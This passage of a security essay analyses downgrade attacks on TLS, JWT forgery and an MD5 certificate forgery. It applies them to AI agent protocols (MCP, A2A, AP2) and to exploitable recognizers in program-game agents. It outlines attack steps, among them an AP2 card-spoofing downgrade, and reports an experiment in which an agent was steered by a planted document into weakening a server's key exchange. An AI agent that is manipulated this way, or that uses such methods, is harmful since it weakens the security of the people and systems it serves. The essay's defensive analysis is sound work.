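Other published figures differ mainly because they cover different servers. Censys' *The FREAK Attack* reports that 26.3% of all HTTPS servers were vulnerable on 3 March 2015, along with 36.7% of those with certificates that browsers trust and 9.6% of those at the million most popular domain names. According to *Attack of the week* (2015), most of the trusted sites belonged to content distribution networks, companies that deliver web pages for many other sites. This probably explains why servers with trusted certificates were vulnerable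 more often than servers in general.

### Logjam: a signature that does not name its cipher suite

Logjam resembles FREAK, but it works even if the client follows the protocol exactly. It was first published in 2015, and *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) gives an updated account. Logjam targets DHE, the form of Diffie-Hellman in which the server signs its half of the exchange. TLS 1.0 also had an export version of DHE, with primes of at most 512 bits.

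1. The client offers ordinary DHE among its cipher suites. The attacker replaces the whole list with export DHE.
2. The server chooses export DHE. The attacker changes this to ordinary DHE in the reply.
3. The server sends a 512-bit prime, a base and its half of the key exchange. It signs these together with the two random numbers from the opening messages. The attacker forwards everything unaltered.
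4. The client checks the signature, which is valid, and sends its own half and its closing MAC.
5. The attacker computes the server's secret exponent and, from it, all the keys of the connection.
6. He sends the client a closing MAC that matches the client's transcript.

In FREAK, the client receives a message that its chosen mode does not allow, whereas in Logjam it receives the message it expects, because ServerKeyExchange has the same format in ordinary and export DHE. Logjam succeeded because the server's signature did not cover the cipher suite, so the client accepted weak parameters as ordinary ones.

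The client could still have detected that the prime was short. Beurdouche and colleagues say that Logjam depends on many clients accepting weak Diffie-Hellman groups, and browsers later began to refuse short primes. But TLS let the server choose the prime, so accepting a short one was not a programming error like the one behind FREAK.

The closing MAC fails to expose the attacker, even though the client's transcript records "ordinary DHE" and the server's records "export DHE". Both sides derive the MAC key from the exchange that the attacker has weakened, so he can compute the key once he has found the server's exponent. He has also seen every message in the client's transcript, so he can compute the tag that the client expects and send it in place of the server's tag, which would not have matched.

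The check does stop an attacker who needs longer than the client will wait. How long he needs depends on how much work he can do beforehand. The best known method for finding the secret exponent is the number field sieve. Its first three stages take up most of the computation and depend only on the prime, so an attacker can complete them once and reuse the results against every server that uses that prime. Adrian and colleagues completed these stages for the two most common 512-bit primes in seven days each, using thousands of processor cores for part of the time. Finding each exponent then took a median of 70 seconds, ranging from 34 to 206. On the same computer, factoring a 512-bit RSA key, as FREAK requires, took about four days.

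The week of work was worthwhile because so many servers used the same primes. Sharing a prime had seemed harmless when each prime was strong enough. One prime, which many versions of the Apache web server contained, accounted for 82% of the vulnerable popular sites, a second for another 10%, and 463 others for the remaining 8%.

A browser may give up before 70 seconds have passed, but Adrian and colleagues list several ways around this:

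- Some command-line programs, such as curl and git, wait a long time or have no time limit at all.
- The attacker can keep a Firefox connection open indefinitely by sending harmless warning messages, which reset its timer.
- Some servers reuse their half of the exchange. Microsoft's software kept it for two hours, so an attacker could compute the exponent during one connection and use it to attack later ones.
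- If the browser uses False Start, the attacker can record its first data and decrypt it at leisure, even if the handshake never finishes.

In early 2015, about 539,000 of the million most popular domains had HTTPS sites, and 8.4% of those sites (about 45,100) were vulnerable to Logjam. Using the two primes they had prepared, the researchers could compromise connections to more than 7% of the HTTPS sites.

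Adrian and colleagues also estimated how many of these sites an attacker could reach if he only listened. Comparing the two estimates shows how much the downgrade adds:

| Groups for which the attacker has done the preparation | Sites exposed if he only listens | Sites exposed if he also forces a downgrade |
|---|---|---|
| All 512-bit groups | 118 (0.0%) | 45,100 (8.4%) |
| All 768-bit groups | 407 (0.1%) | 45,100 (8.4%) |
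| One 1,024-bit group | 98,500 (17.9%) | 205,000 (37.1%) |
| Ten 1,024-bit groups | 132,000 (24.0%) | 309,000 (56.1%) |

For 512-bit groups, forcing a downgrade increases the number of exposed sites about 380-fold. Hardly any ordinary connections used these groups, so a survey of normal traffic would have made the weak option look almost irrelevant. The 1,024-bit rows are more speculative. Adrian and colleagues estimated that hardware costing roughly $13 million could do the advance computation needed to attack one such group per year, but warn that the underlying estimates of computing time could be off by a factor of ten.

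### DROWN: one RSA key for two protocols

*DROWN* (Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues, 2016) showed that leaving SSL 2.0 available for old clients could expose connections that used TLS 1.2. Many operators had left SSL 2.0 on after it proved insecure, especially on mail servers. The conference slides for *DROWN* summarise the common view as "SSLv2 is better than plaintext". Modern clients didn't use SSL 2.0, so keeping it for old ones seemed to put nobody else at risk.

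Their attack has a general form and a special form. Only the special form changes the mode that the client and server use.

In the general form, the attacker records about 1,000 TLS connections that use ordinary RSA key exchange, where the client encrypts a secret with the server's public key. He then opens connections to a server that supports SSL 2.0 and has the same RSA key. This server may be the same machine or another one, such as the company's mail server. By watching how it reacts to altered copies of the recorded ciphertexts, he can decrypt one of the secrets.

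The method builds on a 1998 attack by Daniel Bleichenbacher. Before encrypting a secret with RSA, the client puts it into a fixed format: the bytes 0 and 2, random bytes other than 0, another 0, and then the secret. An attacker can change this plaintext without knowing what it is. In the RSA example above, with modulus 33 and exponent 3, the secret 4 became the ciphertext 31. An attacker who multiplies 31 by 2^3 gets 248, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 33. The ciphertext 17 decrypts to 8, twice the original secret.

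If the server reveals that the changed number still has the right format, the attacker learns roughly how large it is, because numbers that begin with the bytes 0 and 2 all lie in a narrow range. Each such answer rules out many candidates for the original secret, until only one is left.

Servers defended against this by substituting a random secret when the format was wrong and continuing the handshake. This works in TLS because the client must then prove that it knows the secret, which the attacker cannot do whether the format was right or wrong. In SSL 2.0, however, the server sends a message encrypted with the new key before the client has proved anything. With an export cipher, the client also encrypts only five bytes of the key with RSA and sends the other eleven unencrypted.

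The attacker can therefore find the five bytes by trying all 2^40 possibilities, about 1.1 trillion, against the server's message. He then sends the same ciphertext again. If the server uses the same five bytes, they came from the ciphertext, so the format was right. When the format is wrong, the server generates new random bytes each time, a defense that protects TLS servers but here lets the attacker detect the wrong format.

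A TLS secret has 48 bytes, but the SSL 2.0 server expects five, so the attacker must first find an altered ciphertext that fits the SSL 2.0 format. One typical alteration, which multiplies the plaintext by 7/8, has about a one in 7,774 chance of producing a fit. The attacker needs around 10,000 tests to find a ciphertext that fits and another 10,000 to finish the decryption. Each test takes two connections, for a total of about 40,000. The attack also requires about 2^50 trial decryptions, which Aviram and colleagues completed in under eight hours on rented Amazon computers for $440.

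The general attack is not a downgrade under the formal definition, because the client and server run the mode their configurations select and nobody interferes with their messages. The client never opens an SSL 2.0 connection, but the server's support for SSL 2.0 still harms them both because the attacker can use it himself.

The special form does force a choice of mode. It exploits a bug that OpenSSL contained from at least 1998 until March 2015. Affected servers let the client send part of the key unencrypted, even with ciphers that require the whole key to be encrypted, and shifted the encrypted part to make room. An attacker who has recorded an encrypted 16-byte key can set 15 bytes himself and find the remaining one by trying at most 256 values. He then sets 14 bytes to find the next, and so on until he has the whole key. This takes 15 connections and an average of 1,920 trial encryptions.

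The same bug lets the attacker check, with almost no computation, whether a ciphertext has the right format. He can now decrypt a TLS secret in under a minute on one ordinary computer, fast enough to attack a live connection.

1. The client offers several modes, including one with RSA key exchange. The server would have chosen Diffie-Hellman.
2. The attacker answers in the server's place and chooses RSA.
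3. The client encrypts its secret with the RSA key from the server's certificate.
4. The attacker decrypts the secret with the help of the SSL 2.0 server and derives the MAC key.
5. He sends a closing MAC that matches the client's transcript.

On average, the attacker has to try this on about 100 connections before one works, and the attack takes about 27,000 connections to the SSL 2.0 server. The RSA mode he forces can use a 2,048-bit key, which nobody can factor. The mode is weak only because he can use an SSL 2.0 server to help decrypt messages encrypted with that key.

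Aviram and colleagues scanned the internet in early 2016 and found these shares of vulnerable HTTPS servers:

| | General attack | Special attack |
|---|---|---|
| All HTTPS servers | 33% | 26% |
| Those with browser-trusted certificates | 22% | 14% through a shared key, 22% if shared names count too |

Only 17% of all HTTPS servers supported SSL 2.0, but keys shared with other servers almost doubled the number at risk. Some operators believed they had switched SSL 2.0 off, but a second OpenSSL bug let a client choose a cipher the server had not offered. The risk was higher among mail servers on the standard port for delivering mail, where 28% supported SSL 2.0 and 50% had a key that some SSL 2.0 server exposed.

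DROWN succeeded because the old and new protocols used the same RSA key. With separate keys, the flaws in SSL 2.0 would have exposed only SSL 2.0 connections. The shared key explains the general attack better than the special one, in which the attacker needs only a certificate that the client will accept. Suppose a company gives its website and its mail server separate keys, but the mail server's certificate also lists the website's name. If the mail server exposes its key through SSL 2.0, the attacker can present that certificate and pose as the website. Counting such shared names as well raises the last figure in the table from 14% to 22%.

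### The four causes

Each attack would have failed if every server concerned had switched off an old option. In POODLE, the client also supports the old option, SSL 3.0, and could protect itself by refusing it. In the other three, the client never offers the option that the attacker exploits. Alashwali and Rasmussen consider such cases more dangerous because a weak choice on one side is enough.

| Attack | What the attacker exploits | Who supports it | Cause |
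|---|---|---|---|
| POODLE | SSL 3.0 | client and server | The client's fallback took place outside the protected negotiation. |
| FREAK | 512-bit export RSA | server | The client's implementation accepted a message that did not belong to the chosen mode. |
| Logjam | 512-bit export Diffie-Hellman | server | The server's signature did not say which cipher suite it was for. |
| DROWN | SSL 2.0 | the server, or another one with the same key | The old and the new protocol used one RSA key. |

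## Who could attack a negotiation between AI agents

In POODLE, FREAK, Logjam and DROWN, the client and server were both honest, and a third party weakened their connection. An AI agent with several recognizers can end up relying on its weakest one even with no third party between it and its counterpart.

Suppose agent A has two recognizers. The strong one searches for a proof that the other program cooperates. The weak one, left over from an older version, accepts any program that contains the comment "approved". A meets three programs, and each time the proof search fails but the comment is there:

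- B is honest and would normally pass both tests, but an intermediary attacker has altered its code on the way to A so that the proof search fails. A and B still cooperate and get 3 each.
- C comes from a counterpart attacker, an attacker who is himself the other party. He has taken DefectBot and added the comment. A cooperates and gets 0, while C gets 4.
- D is a legacy counterpart, an honest program whose code is too complicated for the proof search. A and D cooperate and get 3 each. If A had no weak test, it would defect. D can read A's code and would defect too, so each would get 1.

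A sees the same test results in all three cases, but they call for different responses. Protecting the code in transit would help with B but not with C. Dropping the weak test would stop C, but A would also lose D.

TLS downgrades resemble an attack by an intermediary. In the program game, the main threat is the other party, because each program receives exactly the code that the other will run, so an intermediary has nothing to alter. A fitting security precedent for the program game would be a verifier that lets the other party choose the test.

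### Tokens that choose their own test

JSON Web Tokens (JWTs) are such a precedent. When a user logs in to a website, the server may give the browser a token that states who the user is. The browser then sends the token along with later requests. It has three parts:

```
header:     {"alg": "RS256"}
payload:    {"user": "bob", "admin": false}
signature:  (a long number)
```

Anyone who holds the token can read and edit its text, but an edit should make the signature invalid. The header specifies the algorithm for checking the signature. RS256 is an RSA signature, which the receiving server checks with the issuer's public key, while HS256 is a MAC with a shared secret key. The standard also allows "none", which is meant for tokens already protected by other means.

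In *Critical vulnerabilities in JSON Web Token libraries* (2015), Tim McLean disclosed that several libraries let the header decide which check to run. In simplified form:

```
def verify(token, key):
    if token.alg == "none":
        return True
    if token.alg == "HS256":
        return mac(key, token.text) == token.signature
    if token.alg == "RS256":
        return rsa_check(key, token.text, token.signature)
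```

Bob has a genuine token but wants administrator access. He changes the token's administrator field from "false" to "true", sets the algorithm to "none" and deletes the signature. The library accepts the token because there is no signature to check.

A library that rejects "none" can still be vulnerable to a switch from RS256 to HS256. Suppose the issuer uses the RSA key from the FREAK example, with modulus 33, public exponent 3 and private exponent 7. If the number 4 represents the text of Bob's genuine token, the issuer signs it by computing the remainder of 4^7 divided by 33, which is 16. The receiving server computes the remainder of 16^3 divided by 33, gets 4 again and accepts the token.

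Bob's altered text corresponds to a different number, say 9. With a real RSA key, he couldn't compute a signature for it, so he writes "HS256" in the header. Suppose the MAC multiplies the text's number by the key and keeps the last two digits. Bob uses the public modulus, 33, as the key, multiplies it by 9 to get 297, and attaches 97 as the signature. The server passes its usual public key to the library. Because the header contains "HS256", the library treats 33 as a secret MAC key, also gets 97, and accepts the signature.

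Both algorithms are sound when used as intended (with real keys and a real MAC). The attack works because the library accepts the same key for either algorithm and lets Bob choose the algorithm. DROWN also exploited a key shared by two protocols, but its attacker needed an honest client's traffic, while Bob needs only his own token. His attack works even if his connection to the server uses the best version of TLS and nobody alters the messages in transit.

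RFC 8725, the best-practice document for JWTs that Sheffer, Hardt and Jones published in 2020, describes both forgeries. It requires libraries to let the calling program specify the acceptable algorithms and to use no others. It also requires each key to work with exactly one algorithm.

A multi-scheme agent gives its counterpart a similar choice. The counterpart's designer can read the agent's list of recognizers and write a program to pass whichever one is easiest to fool. Unlike Bob, the designer doesn't have to name the weak test in a header, because the agent tries every recognizer on the list.

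The comparison is limited because "none" accepts everything, while a proof search accepts only programs for which a certain proof exists. A list of several recognizers therefore doesn't by itself show that a defector can get through. Whether one can depends on what each recognizer establishes about the whole agent.

### A certificate authority forged with MD5

Bob attacked a server that accepted too many kinds of token. *MD5 considered harmful today*, by Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues, describes how researchers used a similar weakness in web browsers in 2008 to pose as almost any website, including sites that used strong cryptography themselves.

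A certificate authority signs a hash of a certificate, which is a short fingerprint computed from the certificate's text. If two certificates have the same hash, a signature on one is valid for the other. For example, if the hash were the last two digits of a number, 1234 and 5634 would both have the hash 34, and anyone who obtained a signature on 1234 could attach it to 5634. A good hash function makes such pairs, called collisions, impractical to find. Researchers had published collisions for MD5, an old hash function, in 2004, but some authorities still used it and browsers still accepted it.

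The attack had four steps:

1. The researchers prepared two certificates with the same MD5 hash. One was for an ordinary website, and the other gave its owner the right to issue certificates. The computation took a day or two on about 200 PlayStation 3 game consoles.
2. They bought the ordinary certificate from a commercial authority that still signed with MD5. The authority filled in the serial number and the time itself, so they had to predict both in advance.
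3. They copied the authority's signature onto the other certificate.
4. With that certificate, they could issue further certificates for any website, and browsers that trusted the commercial authority would accept them.

To prevent abuse, they gave their forged authority an expiry date that had already passed.

A bank could not protect its customers by buying a certificate with a stronger hash from a more careful authority. The browser had no record of which authority or hash function the real bank used, so it accepted any valid certificate with the bank's name on it. An attacker still had to direct the bank's customers to his own server, but after that he was the other party to the connection and did not need to alter a handshake.

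A browser that rejected MD5 would have turned away legacy counterparts, the many honest websites that still had MD5 certificates.

### How deployed agents agree on a version

Deployed AI agents negotiate with each other and with the tools they use, though they don't play the program game. The two most relevant protocols are the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Agent2Agent (A2A). MCP, which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, connects an AI application to tools and data. A2A, which Google introduced in April 2025, lets one agent delegate a task to another.

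In MCP versions dated up to November 2025, a connection begins with a handshake in which the client and server agree on a protocol version (Model Context Protocol, *Lifecycle*, 2025). If the server doesn't know the version the client asks for, it offers another, and the client continues with that version or closes the connection.

The version of 28 July 2026 has no handshake. As Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026) explains, every request states its version, and the server accepts or rejects each request separately. A server that rejects the version must send back a list of those it supports. For example, a client that asks for a nonexistent version gets an error with this list:

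```
"supported": ["2026-07-28", "2025-11-25"]
```

The client should then pick a version that it also supports and try again. A proxy between the two could answer a valid request with this error but leave out the first entry. A client that supports both versions would then choose the 2025 version, and so would the server. This is the same attack as the one on SIGMA-N, except that the proxy removes a version instead of the strong group. MCP's versioning rules include no signature over the list and no closing check that would expose the proxy.

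MCP also has a form of fallback, for clients that need to work with old servers as well as new ones. Model Context Protocol's *Protocol versions*, the guide to its software library for TypeScript programmers, sets out how a client in automatic mode interprets the answer to its first message:

| Answer to the client's first message | What the client does |
|---|---|
| a result or error in the new format | stays with the new version |
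| an HTTP error such as 400, without an error in the new format | falls back to the old handshake |
| a refusal because the client has no permission (401 or 403) | reports an authorization failure |
| a server failure (a code from 500 to 599) | reports the failure |
| no answer over the network | reports a timeout |
| no answer from a program on the same computer | falls back to the old handshake |

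These rules are stricter than those of the browsers in POODLE, which fell back after any failure. To force an MCP client onto the old version over the network, an attacker normally has to forge an answer, because dropping a message isn't enough. But clients that run in a browser also fall back after a certain kind of cross-origin error, which occurs when a server hasn't given a web page permission to read its answer. A web page can't easily tell that error from a broken connection, so dropping the message may be enough to make these clients fall back.

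The application can also skip the first message if it already knows which versions a server supports, for example from a registry (a directory of available servers). If the registry wrongly lists an old server as new, the first request fails. But if it lists a new server as old, the connection succeeds with the old handshake, and nobody notices. The guide describes this risk as a problem of stale records, but tampering with the registry would have the same effect.

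A programmer can prevent the client from falling back to the old version by requiring the new one. By default, however, the library uses the old handshake without trying anything newer, so seeing an old version in network traffic is poor evidence of an attack.

### Agent Cards

An A2A agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that describes what the agent can do and how to reach it. According to Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, the card contains a list of interfaces in order of preference. Each entry gives an address, a message format and a protocol version, and the client uses the first entry it can handle. A card might list these two:

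```
1. JSON-RPC, version 1.0
2. JSON-RPC, version 0.3
```

The agent includes the second entry for older clients. *The A2A 1.0 Milestone* explains that a client built for version 0.3 can't read a card in the 1.0 format, because fields such as the address have moved. A client that supports both versions normally picks 1.0. If somebody deletes the first entry before the client receives the card, the client picks 0.3.

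The client also has to state the version in a header on each request, and a server treats a request without this header as version 0.3. The server software adk-server treats an empty header the same way. A proxy could therefore make a 1.0 request look like a 0.3 request by removing the header. This would probably cause an error more often than a silent downgrade, because the two versions format their messages differently.

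*A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the card also declares how clients should authenticate. The options include API keys, which are fixed secrets that the client sends, and mutual TLS, in which both sides present certificates. If an agent supports both, someone who can edit the card could remove mutual TLS and leave only the API key.

A signature on the card would expose such edits, but signing is optional, as Lotfi and colleagues and *AgentRFC* (2026) both note. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* adds that clients should verify a signature if there is one. An attacker who edits a signed card can therefore delete the signature too. To a client that doesn't require signatures, the result looks like the card of an agent that never signs. But requiring signatures cuts the client off from honest agents that don't sign.

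The signatures use JSON Web Signature, the same format that signed JWTs use. A client has to decide for itself which algorithms and signers to accept, or it risks repeating the mistake that let Bob in.

### What an intermediary would gain

MCP over a network and A2A normally run inside TLS, so someone who only has access to the network traffic can't delete a list entry. The intermediary would have to be a proxy that decrypts and re-encrypts the traffic, or a registry or cache that serves agent cards.

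Such a proxy can weaken a connection by accident. Alashwali and Rasmussen cite measurements in which 10–40% of the TLS connections through proxies offered cryptographic options known to be broken. The browser may have been well configured, but the server received only the proxy's offer.

A malicious proxy gains less from downgrading MCP or A2A than the Logjam attacker gained from downgrading TLS. The Logjam attacker needed the weak mode to read the traffic, while a proxy that decrypts MCP messages can already read and change them. A registry that controls an unsigned agent card can replace the address and send the client to the attacker's own agent, which is usually more useful than changing the protocol version from 1.0 to 0.3.

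An intermediary gains from a downgrade when the newer version protects something the intermediary can't already forge, such as a signed permission to make a payment.

### Downgrades in security analyses of agent protocols

Such permissions are part of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), with which Google lets shopping agents pay on a user's behalf. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added defences against replay, in which someone uses a genuine authorization a second time. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, demonstrated an attack that removes them:

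1. A shopping agent looks for a merchant's Agent Card. The attacker answers first, with a card of his own.
2. His card contains an identifier for the AP2 extension that differs from the genuine one in a single character, a digit "1" in place of the letter "l".
3. The shopping agent compares identifiers only loosely, so it accepts the card and connects to the attacker's address.
4. The attacker's endpoint supports only AP2 0.1. The agent continues with that version and loses the newer defences. All later signature checks still pass.

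The attack requires a shopping agent that makes two mistakes. It has to match the identifier loosely, and it has to accept the older version without complaint. Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment of AP2, so they ran the attack on a test system that they had built themselves. They showed that such an implementation would be vulnerable, but not that anyone uses one. (They also describe Agent Cards as unsigned by specification, although A2A 1.0 makes signatures optional.)

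The attacker starts as an intermediary, because he answers in place of an honest merchant. From step 3 on, he is the other party to the agent's connection. If he passes the transaction on to the real merchant, two honest parties may end up using a weaker version than the strongest one they both support. If he acts as the merchant himself, the agent has no honest partner, so the formal definition of a downgrade no longer applies.

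Lotfi and colleagues looked for flaws in the A2A specification itself. They used language models to turn it into a formal model with 37 states and 76 transitions, and searched for attacks by participants who follow every rule. After checking 16 candidates by hand, they confirmed 11 vulnerabilities, none of which is a version downgrade. The study excluded attacks at the transport layer, so it provides little evidence about intermediaries on the network.

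Their attackers are clients, servers or agents in the middle of a chain of delegation, and some of the findings fit the counterpart attacker closely. An agent can claim any skill on its card, and a client that believes the claim will send the agent confidential data. Signing the card doesn't remove this vulnerability, because the signature proves who published the claim, not whether it is true. In the program game, a signature on DefectBot would also prove only who wrote it.

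Other work describes downgrade risks without demonstrating an attack on version negotiation. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) points out that MCP doesn't require signing or provide a way to pin a server's software version, so someone could reinstall an old release with known flaws. The paper also discusses Agora, a protocol in which agents agree on a document that defines how they will communicate. It warns that agents may accept earlier versions of these documents, which no central body governs. *Breaking the Protocol* (2026) proposes an extension of MCP in which servers present signed credentials, and considers an attacker who strips those credentials from the messages.

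One experiment shows a way to weaken a connection before negotiation starts. In *Nothing Breaks* (2026), an AI agent administers a server and retrieves a document about its key-exchange settings. The document warns that a key exchange designed to resist quantum computers causes failures with older clients, and it recommends a conventional one until the problem is fixed. It contains no instruction to ignore security rules. After reading it, an agent based on GPT-5.1 switched to the weaker setting in all 40 trials. A neutral document of the same length served as the control.

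This is not a downgrade under the formal definition either, because the attacker has changed one of the configurations. Both sides could then negotiate correctly and still use the weaker key exchange. The equivalent attack on an agent with several recognizers would be to persuade the agent, or its developers, to add a weak one.

Nobody appears to have documented a version downgrade attack on MCP or A2A against deployed agents. The closest published example is the AP2 attack on a test system. MCP and A2A are both young, and the current MCP version dates from July 2026, so the lack of cases is weak evidence that the negotiation is secure.

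### Message formats and cooperation

Downgrading MCP or A2A would not make an agent use a weaker cooperation scheme, because these protocols negotiate the version, message format and login method two systems use, not the cooperation scheme. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists "opaque execution" among its principles, meaning that agents work together without revealing their plans or how their tools work. A recognizer can't work this way, because it decides by reading the other agent's program.

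A2A agents can bargain in the messages they exchange, but *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) notes that the A2A specification does not define negotiation, conflict resolution or the search for consensus. The specification also has no equivalent of a promise to cooperate on condition that the other agent does.

Designers could add negotiation through an extension in which agents publish their source code and list the cooperation schemes they support. An intermediary who could edit the code or the list would be in the same position as an attacker who deletes a cipher suite from a security protocol's handshake. The other agent in the negotiation could also attack, without altering any messages, by publishing a program written to pass the weakest recognizer.

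| Case | What the attacker controls | What the victim sees | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediary attacker | the messages, cards or code that pass between two honest parties | an honest counterpart that seems to support only the weak option | an Agent Card without its entry for version 1.0 |
| Counterpart attacker | the whole program or credential that the victim examines | a counterpart that passes one of the victim's tests | a JWT with the algorithm "none" |
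| Legacy counterpart | nothing, because there is no attacker | an honest counterpart that really does support only the weak option | an A2A client built for version 0.3 |

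## When several recognizers make an agent exploitable

Bob's forged token worked because one of the library's checks accepted it. A multi-scheme agent is open to a similar attack only if one of its recognizers accepts a program that defects against the agent. Whether a recognizer does this depends on the whole agent, so the same recognizer can be safe in one agent and unsafe in another.

Nobody seems to have published a general account of this, so the two claims below and their proofs are our own. They build on the definition of an unexploitable agent in Barasz and colleagues. The closest precedents are also in that paper. They are the warning, mentioned earlier, that an agent with a list of acceptable source codes should list only programs that would cooperate with the new version, and JustBot, an agent whose only test is about the wrong program.

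### One unsound recognizer is enough

Let A be a multi-scheme agent, and suppose that all the programs involved halt and none uses chance. A recognizer is sound for the whole agent if every program it accepts cooperates with A. The first claim is that A is exploitable exactly when at least one of its recognizers is not sound for the whole agent. The proof takes three lines:

1. If a recognizer is unsound, it accepts some program P that defects against A. One acceptance is enough for A to cooperate, so P exploits A.
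2. Conversely, if some program P exploits A, then A cooperates with P, so at least one recognizer accepts P.
3. Since P defects against A, that recognizer is unsound.

The proof doesn't depend on the number of recognizers, so an agent that supports a hundred schemes is no more exploitable than an agent that supports one, as long as every recognizer is sound. But a single unsound recognizer, such as one that accepts any program containing the comment "approved", makes the agent exploitable even if all the others are sound.

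In SSL 3.0, an attacker could break a connection by making one side use Diffie-Hellman and the other RSA, even if both methods were secure. A set of sound recognizers can't fail this way, because soundness is defined in terms of the complete agent. But it is hard to check that each recognizer is sound, and the answer can change whenever somebody edits A.

An attacker can exploit A by submitting a program that defects and passes an unsound recognizer. Such a program always exists, but finding it may be hard. Suppose a recognizer accepts any program with the same hash as some approved program. If the hash has two digits, an attacker can keep changing a comment in DefectBot and expect a match after about 100 tries. With a good 256-bit hash, the attacker would need about 2^256 tries, so A would be exploitable by definition but safe in practice. The formal definition of downgrade security avoids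 this mismatch by considering only attackers with realistic computing power.

The claim also assumes that A reads the code its counterpart will actually run. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* describes a version of DUPOC that is given only the probability that its opponent is each of several programs. It cooperates if the programs that provably cooperate with it have a high enough total probability. Suppose the threshold is 80%, and DUPOC is given a 90% probability that a defector is an honest program. This version of DUPOC then cooperates and gets 0, although every proof it found is correct.

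### A safe test can become unsafe in a new agent

The second claim is that a recognizer can be safe in its original program but unsafe inside A. Two examples prove this.

Suppose a designer starts with Cooperate with Copies and adds a proof search to make A, but leaves the old comparison as it was:

```
def is_copy(other):
    return other == COOPERATE_WITH_COPIES
```

In the original program, this test is safe because it accepts only exact copies of that program, and two copies always cooperate with each other. Inside A, the test still accepts Cooperate with Copies, so A cooperates with it. Cooperate with Copies defects because A's text differs from its own. A gets 0 and Cooperate with Copies gets 4, whereas each would get 1 if A did not have this recognizer. The recognizer can never benefit A, because the only program it accepts always defects against A.

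This doesn't require an attacker, and whoever wrote Cooperate with Copies may never have heard of A. If a company updated half of its agents in this way, the new ones would lose to the old ones.

The second example involves proofs. Suppose A contains DUPOC's recognizer in its original form, which looks for a proof that the other program cooperates with DUPOC. An attacker submits this program:

```
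def only_dupoc(other):
    if other == DUPOC:
        return "cooperate"
    return "defect"
```

When DUPOC meets OnlyDupoc, it finds a proof that OnlyDupoc will cooperate with DUPOC, so both programs cooperate and each gets 3. When A meets OnlyDupoc, it finds the same proof and also cooperates, although the proof is correct only about DUPOC. OnlyDupoc defects because A's text differs from DUPOC's, so A gets 0 and OnlyDupoc, the attacker, gets 4.

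Barasz and colleagues call an agent with this test as its only recognizer JustBot, and they point out that a program like OnlyDupoc exploits it, so the flaw doesn't require several recognizers. They also say that one should not expect to meet a naturally occurring JustBot. That seems less certain for multi-scheme agents, since a designer who copies recognizers from existing programs could create the same flaw by leaving one line unchanged. An online discussion, *is there only one fairbot*, includes short programs for JustBot and FairBot (another name for DUPOC). They differ only in the code that the opponent receives during the proof. FairBot passes its own code, while JustBot passes a fixed copy of FairBot's code.

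Ordinary testing might not reveal the mistake. The following table compares two versions of A, one that runs its check on DUPOC and one that runs it on A itself. Each entry lists A's payoff first, and the search limits are large enough for the proofs to be found.

| Counterpart | A asks "does it cooperate with DUPOC?" | A asks "does it cooperate with A?" |
|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
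| CooperateBot | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| DUPOC | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| a copy of A | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| OnlyDupoc | 0, 4 | 1, 1 |

Only the last row differs, and a designer who had never thought of such a program would not test it. Barasz and colleagues help explain this with a proof about modal agents, which act on what they can prove about other programs' behavior and ignore how the code is written. JustBot behaves exactly like FairBot, so no modal agent can treat the two differently, and none can exploit JustBot. An additional recognizer may remove this protection by making A behave differently from FairBot, because whenever two modal agents treat some modal opponent differently, some modal agent cooperates with one of them and defects against the other.

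### Asking about the complete agent

The fix is to make the recognizer look for a proof that the other program cooperates with A, the complete agent with all its recognizers. If the formal system proves only true statements, any program that passes this test does cooperate with A, so the recognizer is sound for the whole agent. No such proof exists for OnlyDupoc, so A defects and each program gets 1.

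A program needs access to its own code to ask this question. The rules of the game can provide that code as an input. Alternatively, as Oesterheld notes, a program can contain instructions for reproducing its own text. In both cases, the question stays up to date when the designer adds another recognizer. The other schemes need the same change:

| Recognizer taken from | Question in its old form | Question about A |
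|---|---|---|
| Cooperate with Copies | Is the text identical to Cooperate with Copies? | Is the text identical to A? |
| DUPOC | Is there a proof that it cooperates with DUPOC? | Is there a proof that it cooperates with A? |
| CIMCIC | Is there a proof that it cooperates with CIMCIC if CIMCIC cooperates? | Is there a proof that it cooperates with A if A cooperates? |
| epsilon-grounded Fair Bot | What does it do when it receives that program's code? | What does it do when it receives A's code? |

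The repaired A can still cooperate with DUPOC. Each agent cooperates if it proves that the other cooperates, and by Löb's theorem both proofs exist, just as they do for two DUPOCs. A's other recognizers don't interfere, because they can only give A more reasons to cooperate.

A theorem in Critch covers this case more generally. It shows that two agents cooperate if each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will, and if their search limits are large enough. The agents may also cooperate for other reasons. A runs its recognizers before its proof search, so the theorem applies to A only if those recognizers can be proved to always halt.

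The unrepaired test resembles the server's signature in Logjam, which did not specify the cipher suite it was for. A treats a valid proof about DUPOC as a proof about A, much as the client accepted a valid signature from the wrong kind of handshake. TLS 1.3 fixed this by making the signature cover the handshake transcript. A similar repair is for A to include its complete code in the statement it tries to prove.

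Replacing DUPOC with some other stand-in would not help. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes an attempt to judge programs by running them against a simple strategy, which fails because an opponent can read the program it is playing against and behave differently in the test than in the real game. The paper concludes that patching one such trick does not solve the problem.

### Trying the strong recognizers first

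A designer might hope to make a weak recognizer safe by giving it the lowest priority. Many TLS servers prefer their strongest cipher suite, and two honest parties that both support it will use it if nobody interferes. Similarly, A would use its proof search whenever possible and rely on the "approved" comment only for old programs that the search can't handle.

This doesn't protect A from a defector. Suppose A meets DefectBot with the comment added. The proof search correctly finds no proof of cooperation, so A moves on to the next recognizer, which finds the comment, and A cooperates. Adding more sound recognizers before the weak one doesn't help. A sound recognizer never accepts a program that defects against A, so every defector still reaches the weak one.

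In TLS, both honest parties can use the strong option, so an attacker has to stop them from using it. In the program game, the defector doesn't need to pass the strong test, because a multi-scheme agent responds to a failed test only by running the next one, whatever order the tests are in.

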